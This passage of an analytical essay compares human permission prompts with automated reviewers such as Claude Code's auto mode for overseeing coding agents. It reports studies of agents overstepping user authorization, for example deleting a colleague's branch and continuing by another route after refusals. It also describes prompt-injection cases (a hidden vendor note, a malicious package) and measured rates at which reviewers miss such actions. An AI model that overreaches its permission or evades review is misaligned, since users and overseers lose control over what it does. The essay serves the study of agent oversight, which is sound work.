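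Critics might reply that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent asks the person to authorise actions in a plan that is already running. They also think agents are improving too quickly for people to adapt in time. This second answer is weaker, because participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment improved between rounds, which suggests that people can adapt quickly, at least in part, if they find out what they missed, though ordinary permission prompts rarely provide that information.

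Some argue that better explanations will solve the problem, but Mitchell and colleagues reply that people seldom study explanations closely and may trust a wrong answer more because it comes with one. They agree that better tools are necessary, but tools can't give tired reviewers time to rest. Others expect training to align agents so well with human wishes that supervision becomes unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that much of this training relies on human preferences, and people tend to prefer fluent, agreeable answers even when such answers make them less sceptical.

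Bainbridge's remedies depend on how quickly a failure develops and how serious it would be. She suggests letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that isn't possible. For failures that develop within seconds, she wants a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, she says they shouldn't build the plant. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) examines intermediate levels of automation, in which people and computers share a task so that the person stays involved.

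The evidence from agents best supports improving checkpoints, since expertise and well-chosen tests helped people find mistakes. Approval fatigue is a reason to have fewer checkpoints. The case for less autonomy depends more on the stakes, because even a good reviewer will miss some errors and some losses may be too great to risk.

Some companies accept that people do a poor job when they must approve everything, and respond by giving agents more freedom. Babak Hodjat, chief AI officer at the technology services company Cognizant, told TechTarget that people there must sign off on certain transactions, but that the company wants agents to decide more on their own as it comes to trust them. Another agent may then choose which transactions a person sees, much like Osmani's manager agent. People would get fewer prompts and might give each one more attention, but they would depend on that agent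 to flag the right transactions.

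## The view that automated review can replace human approval

If people approve actions without reading them, a company can have software review every action instead. People then choose the task, set the limits and handle exceptions, while the software judges individual actions. An automated reviewer doesn't tire after fifty prompts, and it can check commands at any hour.

Amazon and Anthropic both argue for this division of work. Amazon relies mainly on permissions that engineers write in advance and that give the same result every time, while Anthropic uses a language model to check whether each action fits what the user asked for.

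### Amazon's case for fixed limits

Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, made the company's case against human-in-the-loop governance to The Register in June 2026, in *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance*. He compares repeated approval requests to hospital alarms, which nurses stop answering reliably after weeks of false ones. According to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*, Amazon gives each agent its own identity, so its logs distinguish what an agent did on Eric's behalf from what Eric did himself. Permissions come in layers: a fixed ban on destructive actions, a maximum set of privileges for each agent, and narrower permissions generated for each task. Generating the narrower permissions is still hard, because something has to work out what the user's task requires.

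*Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, gives a fuller account of Amazon's position and summarises what AWS told the US standards agency NIST. It argues that companies should enforce limits outside the agent, on the tools it can use and the data it can reach, because language models are "probabilistic reasoning engines, not security enforcement mechanisms". It also argues that logs must be out of the agent's reach, just as a company wouldn't let employees edit their own audit records. In separate guidance, AWS tells customers to assume an agent can do anything its permissions allow.

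A credential that can't delete branches would protect "billing-fix" whatever the agent, the reviewer or the developer believed about it, but it would also block deletion of the other 39 branches, which the developer wanted gone. A permission system can't distinguish a stale branch from one that a colleague needs unless somebody has recorded the difference, so fixed limits work best for actions that nobody should take during the task.

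Amazon keeps human approval for a short list of actions, such as changing high-value production data, starting a financial transaction or sending sensitive information outside the company. AWS warns that requiring approval for everything would shift liability to "humans who have been placed in a position to fail". For the actions on the list, a company should record what the agent recommended, what the person decided and what happened. Once the recommendations, decisions and outcomes have agreed for long enough, the company can let the agent perform that type of operation with review afterwards, and eventually with full autonomy. It can bring approval back if things go wrong.

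One problem I see with this route is that someone who approves everything will nearly always agree with the agent, so the record will support giving the agent more autonomy exactly where the human check has stopped working. Recording what happened helps, but a missing branch may go unnoticed until its owner returns from leave.

Amazon objects to repeated approval of routine actions, but it has not given up on checkpoints elsewhere. AWS advises customers to require a person's approval before code enters a protected branch, and Amazon itself added peer review after the Kiro outage.

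The 2026 Singapore Consensus takes a similar position in its companion report on agents, where human oversight is the last of ten principles. People can't approve every action in a long run, so they should decide at defined points, based on how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. AI-assisted oversight is acceptable, as are approval, live monitoring and review in batches. Developers can relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable, but they shouldn't grant that autonomy by default. Anthropic's auto mode fits this last condition less well. Anthropic tested it before changing the default, but by November 2026, as Soldani records, interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan started in auto mode, whatever a new user meant to do.

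### How auto mode reviews an action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the design at launch in March 2026. An action passes through these steps:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead without review. So do actions covered by the user's narrower allow-rules.
2. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because the developer can inspect them later through version control.
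3. Everything else goes to the reviewer, including typed commands, web requests and changes outside the project. A fast first check gives a single yes or no, and its instructions tell it to lean towards blocking.
4. If the first check objects, a slower second check examines the same material, reasons through it and makes the final decision.
5. If the second check blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer route instead of working around the block.
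6. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops the agent and turns to the user. In an unattended run with nobody to ask, it ends the process.

The reviewer receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the reviewer to a bad decision. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, which might contain hidden instructions from an attacker. A separate filter scans that content before it reaches the agent and adds a warning if it looks like an attempt to take control of the agent.

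Removing material from what the reviewer sees has a drawback. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked the name up or invented it. But when Anthropic put the material back, the reviewer got worse at spotting overreach, meaning actions that serve the user's goal but go beyond what the user authorized. Anthropic also tried showing the reviewer only the agent's actions, without the user's messages. This produced the fewest misses, but the reviewer then blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

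Anthropic has since given the reviewer more context. It now receives the current state of the repository before a command that could discard uncommitted work, and before an upload it gets information on whether the destination is public or private. Anthropic has also identified some actions the reviewer should never approve, such as sending code or passwords to an outside service. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to run it personally or leave auto mode.

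### Overreach and the problem of consent

In March, Anthropic reported that the full system blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees' agents. It missed 17% of 52 real cases of overreach and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside.

The 17% miss rate is the more informative one because the agent actually attempted those actions while helping someone. But it is based on about nine misses in 52 cases, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the sample excludes overreach that nobody noticed.

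The first check alone would have blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the overreach. Adding the second check cut unnecessary blocks to about a twentieth of that rate but more than doubled the misses. A company that cared less about interruptions could reasonably have accepted more unnecessary blocks in exchange for fewer misses.

Gusto found a block in about 10% of its sessions, which could reflect real danger, false alarms or both. Anthropic presents the figure as evidence that the reviewer is "doing real work". But if the reviewer blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a session of 25 such actions has about a 10% chance of at least one block.

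Most of the misses that Anthropic examined were mistakes about consent. The reviewer correctly identified an action as dangerous, for example because it would delete something or overwrite a project's shared history, but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request), which can mean tidying the code and doesn't mention overwriting history. In other cases, the reviewer treated the user's approval of an earlier, similar action as permission for the new one.

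A better detector of dangerous commands wouldn't remove most of these errors, because the same deletion can be overreach in one session and the assigned task in another. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

### Why outside tests give such different results

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks testing an automated reviewer by inserting artificial attacks into real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks, Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, and Apollo tested it again with other attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Anthropic reports that the strengthened reviewer caught about half of the unseen attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but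 that includes the attacks Anthropic had used to strengthen the reviewer, so the result on the unseen attacks is better evidence of a general improvement. Anthropic warns that 7% isn't the rate to expect in ordinary use.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test attacks that hide instructions in outside content. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against an OpenAI model under Codex's auto-review. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no reviewer, so auto mode had almost nothing left to block in this test. Simon Willison, an independent developer who writes about this kind of attack, responded in August that he would like more independent confirmation. He accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but he prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

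The least favourable result comes from Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests in which the goal was clear but the permitted target, scale or level of risk was not. The requests covered cleaning up branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and removing old build files. According to Machine Heart's summary of the paper, *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the agent took 253 actions, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorized. Auto mode let 115 of those 142 through, a miss rate of 81%.

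| What the reviewer faced | Share missed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside | 5.7% |
| Artificial attacks placed in real coding sessions | 12%, then 7% after changes |
| 52 real cases of overreach | 17% |
| 142 overreaching actions on ambiguous requests | 81% |

Part of the gap comes from what Ji and colleagues counted. More than a third of the agent's actions were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without review. Without those edits, the miss rate falls to 70.3%, or 64 of 91. The other 51 misses never reached the reviewer. Counting them is fair in a test of the product, since the user is harmed either way, but it makes the overall miss rate a weaker measure of the reviewer's judgment.

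The choice of cases probably explains most of the remaining gap between the 17% and 81% miss rates. A miss rate is an average over the cases tested. Suppose, hypothetically, that a reviewer misses 5% of blatant overreach and 80% of borderline overreach. It will miss 17% of a set in which about one case in six is borderline, and 80% of a set of only borderline cases, so both reported figures could be right. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, while Anthropic used cases that had already struck someone as wrong. Neither figure measures how often an agent overreaches in ordinary work.

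The reviewer missed 94.4% of overreaching actions when the request concerned a single object and 77.6% when it covered the widest range. It also wrongly blocked 34.8% of permitted actions in high-risk settings, compared with 9.2% in low-risk ones. It seems to have responded more to signs of danger than to the limits of the user's permission, much as Anthropic found in its own misses. Deleting one wrong branch, as in the "billing-fix" case, looks more routine than a mass deletion, and is the kind of action this reviewer handles worst.

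It can also be hard to tell from a command whether it is dangerous. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of "make clean", which normally removes temporary files. The project's own instructions determine what it deletes, and if they are badly written, that could include the source code. They built 102 tasks in which a tool did damage that its command didn't reveal. Six existing approval systems allowed harm in 35.3% to 94.1% of these tasks.

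Caper, the system built by Wu, Chen and colleagues, first runs the command in an isolated environment. A model then examines a summary of what changed and either keeps the result or restores the earlier state. With Caper, harm followed in 7.8% of the tasks, and it blocked only 1.0% of matched tasks in which the same command was harmless. Its lead was smaller on 682 tasks from a benchmark by other researchers, where harm followed in 6.7% of tasks, against at least 14.8% for its rivals. Anthropic's auto mode was among the six rivals, but the team ran it with an OpenAI model as the reviewer, so the comparison doesn't measure the product as sold.

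Caper's approach is attractive for files because the system can restore them, but it can't recall an email or a payment. The approach would also show the reviewer that "billing-fix" had disappeared, but not that anyone needed it.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. Crosley writes in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that, after a researcher reported a successful attack on auto mode, the company described the automated reviewer as a best-effort measure rather than a security guarantee. Anthropic's position is closer to Amazon's than their different products suggest, since both would put firm limits around the agent and have a person handle the worst cases.

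### When the permission is on record

Automated reviewers can do much better when somebody has written the permission down. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, tested whether these reviewers respect what a user has authorized. They kept each operation identical and changed only the evidence of permission. For instance, a refund is allowed while an employee has delegated authority to make it and forbidden once someone withdraws that authority. Each of the 50 scenarios had two permitted versions and two forbidden ones, so a reviewer that approved or refused everything would get half the versions wrong.

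Three security experts labelled the 200 cases, and 160 of them were used for the test. Two of the eight automated reviewers judged all 160 correctly. Others did badly, and one designed to detect unsafe content allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden operations. It had learned to recognise harmful text, which is little help when the operation's text is the same in both versions.

The study didn't include auto mode, and its conditions were easier than those in a coding session. Each reviewer received a written policy and the relevant evidence, whereas Claude Code's reviewer may have only an instruction like "clean up old branches". I think the results of Jing and colleagues, together with the 81% from Ji and colleagues, show that good models can apply an existing permission but struggle when they have to guess how far a vague one extends.

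Jing and colleagues also show why a count of blocked actions can mislead. In one run with a small model, the system blocked all 80 forbidden operations, but the model had refused only 22 of them. For the other 58, it produced an answer that the software couldn't use, so the software blocked the operation by default. Because of the same fault, only 10 of the 80 permitted operations went through. A different output format raised that number to 71 and still let no forbidden operation through.

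### Whether agent and reviewer share blind spots

A reviewer adds protection only if it objects to some actions the agent wrongly treats as acceptable. At launch, auto mode's reviewer ran on Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, as did the agent in the test by Ji and colleagues. If that model takes "old branches" to include a colleague's unfinished work, it may do so both as agent and as reviewer. Withholding the agent's explanations from the reviewer prevents the agent from persuading it, but the reviewer can still make the same mistake on its own.

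The catch rate in the filter arithmetic reflects this problem only if somebody measures it on the agent's own mistakes rather than on dangerous commands written by a tester. Anthropic's reviewer missed a larger share of real overreach than of artificial data theft, as we would expect if the reviewer and the agent share blind spots. But the two sets contained different kinds of harm, and data theft may be easier to recognise. Testing reviewer models from several companies on the same set of real overreaching actions would help to separate these explanations.

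Jing and colleagues provide some evidence on combining AI reviewers, using 1,215 requests based on public examples of access rules. The smaller of two Qwen3.5 models wrongly approved 261 forbidden requests. Adding the larger one as a second reviewer stopped 260 of them. Models from the same family therefore don't have to make the same errors, at least when one is much more capable.

A second reviewer can also block many legitimate requests while preventing few errors. The larger Qwen model made only one wrong approval alone. Adding a reviewer from OpenAI removed that error but rejected 171 legitimate requests that the first model had allowed. Users who face that many refusals may switch the reviewer off or widen the agent's permissions, as Jing and colleagues warn, leaving them with less protection than they started with.

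Independence matters more as agents become more capable. The Singapore Consensus observes that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI internally, which can make the oversight itself hard for people to verify. A person who checks a sample of the reviewer's decisions could find errors that the reviewer shares with the agent, provided the sample includes actions the reviewer allowed. Auto mode brings a person in after repeated blocks, so it draws attention to actions that were stopped before they could do harm.

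### Who writes the rules

Under manual approval, the person answering the prompt applies their own standards, but in auto mode most of the standards come from Anthropic. The reviewer follows fixed instructions for interpreting actions and consent, though users can change which systems it trusts, what it blocks and what it exempts. According to Anthropic, the default version has more than twenty blocking rules and trusts only the repository the agent is working in.

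A written policy has advantages over a tired approver's private judgment. Users can print auto mode's default rules, argue about them and apply the same ones to every session. Administrators can add prohibitions that individual developers can't override by asking. A company with strict duties to its customers may well prefer this to having hundreds of employees each decide what looks safe.

A developer who never opens the settings works under a policy she didn't write and probably hasn't read. Anthropic chose how many missed dangers to accept in exchange for fewer interruptions, and its product becomes more useful when it interrupts less. The general rules also can't cover local facts, such as a team keeping four-month-old billing work on an unmerged branch. Somebody on the team could add a rule to protect that branch, but only if they foresaw the mistake, and people who can foresee a mistake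 are the least likely to need a reviewer to stop it.

Setting limits in advance is hard because people have to imagine what an agent might do, while a permission prompt shows them a real action. The prompt is useful only if they read it, but when they do, they may notice something that no one thought to put in a rule.

### Predicting consent and giving it

Consent changes what someone else may do, so when the developer approves a list of deletions that includes "billing-fix", the agent has her permission, even if she chose badly. An automated reviewer that approves the same list is only estimating that her earlier words covered it. If the estimate is wrong, the agent has acted without her permission, however sensible the estimate was.

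Anthropic instructs the reviewer to treat anything the agent chooses by itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise, even if the action serves the user's goal. Auto mode also checks a task when one agent hands it to another, because the first agent's instruction looks like a user request to the agent receiving it. An action that no person asked for could therefore appear fully authorized from then on.

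One objection is that people delegate decisions all the time. A manager who lets an assistant book her travel has consented to flights she never reviews, and nobody thinks the assistant is forging her agreement. A developer who deliberately turns on auto mode has also agreed to let an automated procedure decide for her. I think this answers the worry for routine work, because the developer has given general consent and the reviewer applies it.

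The answer is weaker when auto mode is the default, because a user who has never considered the setting has made no such decision. It also covers only what the developer has the right to give away, and the colleague on leave never agreed to lose four months of work. A human approver couldn't agree for her either and would also be guessing what she wanted, but he could message her and wait for a reply.

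Asking for approval can also change what the user wants. The developer may want "all the old branches" gone until she sees "billing-fix" on the list and remembers whose it is. Someone predicting her wishes perfectly from her original request would have concluded that she wanted it deleted. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single actions, which suggests that people often work out what they want by looking at a specific proposal. A reviewer that reads only what the user has already said can't reproduce the effect of showing the user that proposal.

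Software can therefore take over more of the approver's work where the user has clearly stated a permission, and less where the permission depends on a choice she hasn't yet made. Auto mode only partly follows this division. It asks the user after the reviewer blocks several actions in a row, and the agent may ask earlier, but if the reviewer mistakes a vague request for consent, the action goes ahead without anyone asking her. A reviewer that referred vague requests to the user would restore some prompts, including one about a branch called "billing-fix".

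## How often people stop a dangerous action they are asked to approve

An approval prompt about the "billing-fix" branch protects it only if the developer who reads the prompt says no. The protection a company loses by removing approval therefore depends on how often people stop harmful actions. If a person stops a share c of the harmful actions an agent proposes, removing that person and putting nothing in their place multiplies the number that get through by 1/(1 − c), assuming the agent keeps proposing the same actions. That means 11% more harmful actions get through if the person was stopping one in ten, and ten times as many if they were stopping nine in ten.

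The views in this debate differ in what they assume about the catch rate, the share of dangerous actions that approvers stop. People who say approval was already failing expect a low rate, and the case for automated review holds only if the model's rate is higher than the person's. The view that removing approval only makes harm more frequent is compatible with any rate, but the rate determines whether harm becomes slightly more frequent or many times more frequent. The view that removing approval changes the kind of harm is true only if approvers stop close to 100% of the most serious actions.

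### One dangerous prompt in a coding session

Anthropic measured this rate directly in an experiment it published in August 2026. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 people for a coding study. They are called professional testers in Anthropic's post and paid developers in a chart caption quoted by Simon Willison. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

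Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused to approve a dangerous command. Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Anthropic also reports how often the testers and auto mode disagreed, and subtraction gives the other cells of the table.

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused the command | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
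| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers to auto mode as a second check would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943. Removing the testers without replacing them would have let through 1,053 commands instead of 910, an increase of 16%. On these figures, removing the automated reviewer would let through far more commands than removing the person.

The testers also did worse on the dangerous commands that auto mode allowed, where human review was most needed. They refused 6 of these 116 commands (5.2%), compared with 14.6% of the commands that auto mode blocked. If their mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. The commands that auto mode missed may have looked more ordinary to the testers too. But six is a small number, and Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used. If the same few were repeated often,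 these counts could depend on the peculiarities of one or two of them.

People refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This fits the older research on how attention decays, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue can't explain most of the misses, because even if testers had kept up the early refusal rate throughout, they would have refused about 179 commands instead of 143, and five out of six would still have gone through.

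### Reasons the testers might have clicked "allow"

Anthropic sells the product that won this comparison and used the result to justify making it the default. The outside vendor recorded the testers' answers, which offers some protection against bias, but Anthropic chose the question.

The setting may have made the testers look more careless than they would be at work. They were not protecting their own code, and a tester who assumed the study's machine held nothing valuable had a sensible reason to click "allow". Developers say they reason this way in real work too. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners, and 82.2% said they were more likely to grant a permission in a controlled or isolated environment. But the testers also knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

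The experiment tested only obvious dangers, which makes the low rate at which people stopped them more worrying but probably also made auto mode look better than it is. A destructive command inserted into a session probably has little to do with what the tester asked for, so it is easier to recognise as unauthorized. Auto mode missed 81% of the overreach on Ji and colleagues' vague requests. There is no matching figure for people, but a developer who asks an agent to "clean up old branches" knows what she meant, while auto mode has to infer it. She could well do better than auto mode if she reads the approval prompt.

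Other dangerous actions might get past both auto mode and a human reviewer. Willison imagines a malicious software package whose instructions tell the agent to download model files before running the tests. The download command runs a second malicious package, which steals the user's data. He can't see how any version of auto mode would stop this, and a person would see the same harmless-looking command.

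The results also don't include how often the testers refused harmless commands. Without that figure, it's hard to tell whether they refused the dangerous command because they read it or because they refused some commands at random. Claude Code users reject about 3% of prompts in ordinary use. If the testers refused routine commands at a similar rate, they refused the dangerous one four or five times as often, so at least some of them were reading what they were asked to approve.

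### Harm in real sessions

In addition to the experiment, Anthropic studied real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10.

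Harm of level 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of manual sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. The gap could simply be due to developers choosing manual approval for their riskiest work.

The flagging could also produce a difference between the two percentages, because both are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode led to 20 serious harms in the same number of sessions. If the safety systems flagged 317 of the manual sessions and 833 of the auto mode sessions, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the modes were equally safe. The number of flagged sessions and the total number of sessions for each mode would settle this, but Anthropic doesn't publish them.

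It is also unclear how many of the harmful actions in manual sessions were shown to a person for approval. If a user's allow-rule covered the harmful command, no prompt appeared. Those sessions are evidence about the danger of allow-rules, and they can't be used to measure how well developers judge prompts. The comparison is therefore better evidence about how people use manual mode, including their allow-rules, than about how often people who read a request catch a harmful action.

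### When approving is the whole job

People catch far more dangerous actions in studies where their only task is to approve or refuse requests. For *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) recruited 80 volunteers through social media and gave each of them 12 requests from an agent, half of them harmful. In one example, a user asks the agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor "summary totals only". Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine, and only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's rule.

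Each volunteer used one of four displays, and each display had 20 volunteers and 120 harmful requests. Volunteers approved 55.0% of the harmful requests with an ordinary prompt and 43.3% when the prompt also gave the exact details of the action. When the display added the user's original instruction and a log of everything the agent had done, they approved 32.5%. The last display arranged the same facts around a plain statement of what the action would do, for example that an attachment came from raw invoice rows, and volunteers approved 24.2%.

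The adjusted difference between the last two displays was a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, but this is uncertain, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The larger drop, from 55.0% to 32.5%, came from giving people more information. Some of what looks like carelessness in an approver may therefore be a lack of information, which would affect a rested and conscientious person too.

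The consequence statement roughly doubled the median decision time, from 16.3 seconds with the ordinary prompt to 33.2 seconds. At the slower pace, a developer would need almost two hours to approve 200 actions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), cited by Hossain and colleagues, found that a display which helped people find an agent's errors faster also increased their false confidence.

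In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of everyday tasks such as email, travel and shopping. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who were asked to approve each action blocked 59.6% of the overreach.

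One action pulled that average down. The assistant offered to call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do, and 30 of 34 people let it. Excluding that action, people blocked about 68%. Approving the call is hard to count as a mistake, since a traveller can authorise a helpful offer by accepting it. People also sometimes approved what they had earlier rejected, which is a better sign of poor reviewing. Among participants who set their own rules, Yan identified 56 overreach requests for the kind of action they had earlier said the assistant should never take, and they approved 24 of them.

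The table shows what each catch rate would mean if a company removed the person and put nothing in their place.

| Who decided, and on what | Share of harmful or overreaching requests stopped | Number getting through if nobody were asked |
|---|---|---|
| Paid testers, one obviously dangerous command during coding | 13.6% | 1.2 times as many |
| Volunteers with an ordinary prompt, half the requests harmful | 45.0% | 1.8 times as many |
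| People approving every action of a simulated day | 59.6% | 2.5 times as many |
| Volunteers with a statement of the consequence, half the requests harmful | 75.8% | 4.1 times as many |

People stopped the most obvious danger least often. Anthropic's testers were busy with a coding task and met one bad request among many good ones. People in the other two studies only had to judge requests, and met a bad one every two or three decisions. This suggests that attention matters more than the ability to recognise danger. But the studies also differed in their participants, tasks and definitions of harm, so the comparison can't show how much each difference contributed.

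The higher rates would be hard to sustain in ordinary work. Volunteers who saw the consequence statement also refused 14.2% of harmless requests. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, a reviewer who refused at the same rates would turn down about 142 harmless requests and have a 76% chance of stopping the harmful one. Few developers would put up with that for long. They would probably start refusing fewer requests, and so catch fewer harmful ones.

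### Fewer prompts and clearer warnings

One possible remedy is to have software pick out the suspicious actions and ask a person only about those. Yan tested a version of this in which a model let 8 of the 18 actions through and sent the other 10, including all 7 cases of overreach, to the participant. Participants approved 46.1% of the overreach, compared with 40.3% when they were asked about every action.

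In that design, overreaching actions went ahead only when a person approved something the model had held back. Blocking all ten actions would have stopped all seven overreaching actions, but also three the user needed. Cutting the number of prompts and raising the share that deserved refusal didn't make people better at refusing. The test lasted only about 11 minutes, though, so fatigue had little time to build up, even for those who answered all 18 prompts. Over a working day, the difference between 10 prompts and 18, or between 3 and 300, could matter much more.

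The prompts also didn't tell participants that the model had doubts. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that warnings worked best when they interrupted the person's work and made the problem easy to check. Its 303 participants used agents that an attacker had compromised. In one scenario, a hidden note in a résumé biased the assistant's hiring advice. Only 8.6% of participants noticed that something was wrong, although 75.3% had felt confident that they could perceive AI risks. This shows how rarely people become suspicious of an agent on their own, as they need to when a prompt carries no warning. The study didn't measure how often people reject a dangerous action at a permission prompt, since nobody asked the participants to approve the attack.

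People who watch a computer-use agent provide some protection. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested agents on websites with dark patterns, which are designs that steer visitors towards choices they wouldn't otherwise make. One agent, asked to subscribe to a content creator, agreed to personalised advertising because the page made this look compulsory. People supervising an agent could override it and let it carry on. They avoided more of the manipulation than the agent did alone, but still fell for some of it. Supervising narrowed their attention and added to their mental load, so a person following the agent's progress could miss a ticked box elsewhere on the page. Many of these designs also work on people, so a human supervisor is a less independent check here than on a coding agent.

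### Judging plans instead of single actions

Claude Code users approve 97% of single actions but reject 39% of plans. Anthropic thinks the high approval rate suggests that many people click without reading, but acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Salerno and colleagues quote an earlier figure of 93%, so the habit may be growing, or the two figures may cover different users or settings.

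The share of requests that people approve can't show what share of the harmful ones they stop. Suppose ten of 10,000 requests are harmful. A perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all requests and so look more careless than Claude Code's users. Users who approve 97% reject 300 requests, which could include all ten harmful ones or none.

The 39% rejection rate for plans also needs caution. It shows that people read plans and have opinions about them, but a developer may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to danger, such as the wrong library or an odd order of work. Developers interrupt agents mostly to correct their direction, and they probably reject plans for similar reasons.

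There are still good reasons to expect people to judge plans better than individual actions. The developer sees a plan once, before the work starts, when she is already thinking about what she wants. A plan also shows how the steps fit together, and Hossain and colleagues found that people approved fewer harmful requests when they could see how an action related to the user's instruction and the agent's earlier steps. But a summary can leave out details that matter. For harms that depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 requests with the consequence statement and 7 of 30 with the plain log.

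When people set even broader rules, they mostly put off deciding. Yan asked 35 participants to set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or accessing private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions when prompted. They then approved 66.8% of the overreach they were asked about, a higher rate than in either of the other groups. For private information, 23 of the 35 chose "ask", although "never" would have blocked two cases of overreach and nothing useful. They couldn't have known this when they set the rule, and keeping the choice open was reasonable, but it protected them less than they might have supposed. They reported feeling as much in control as the other participants did.

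These results favor a middle level of review, where the person judges a specific piece of work and can see its consequences. A direct test would hide the same dangerous step in a plan for one group and in a permission prompt for another, then compare how many people in each group stopped it. Anthropic has the product and the users to run this test, but its published figures compare only how often people say no.

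### What developers say about their own approvals

Surveys can't measure how often people stop a dangerous action, but they show what people think they review closely. In Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers, 105 said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of those 105, 61% said they often approved at least one kind of agent action without close review. The figure was 67% among developers who reviewed code less carefully, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

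The 61% may overstate the problem, because the survey asked about seven kinds of action and the figure would include a developer who approves web searches without close review but reads every deletion. Developers seem to take more care with actions they consider dangerous, but some still often approve even these without looking closely. For individual kinds of action, the share of all developers who often approved without close review ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

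Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve actions faster. The 65 developers working on safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone, also reported more approvals without close review than the other developers for six of the seven kinds of action.

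Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line record of what an agent changed, less often approved destructive commands or changes to production settings without close review. Reading diffs may train people to look for specifics, or careful people may both read diffs and review commands closely.

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and then ran a survey. Of the 107 people who answered its questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 56.1% said they would never grant an agent administrator access.

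Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous requests, fewer than we would expect if people checked such requests more carefully. The testers may have had less at stake, as the sandbox explanation suggests, or people may overestimate how carefully they check. In a preliminary study of 12 people by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants accepted plausible work without checking it thoroughly and realised this only afterwards, which supports the second explanation. People may also intend to check deletions more carefully but still miss one, because they don't notice while skimming that the request is a deletion.

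Even a refusal may not prevent the harm. One of the practitioners interviewed refused several requests from Codex during a debugging session. The agent then stopped asking and continued with a different approach, and he couldn't tell whether it respected his refusals. All of these experiments count refusals, which assumes that the agent treats "no" as ruling out the result and not just the command.

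### Trained reviewers and rare requests

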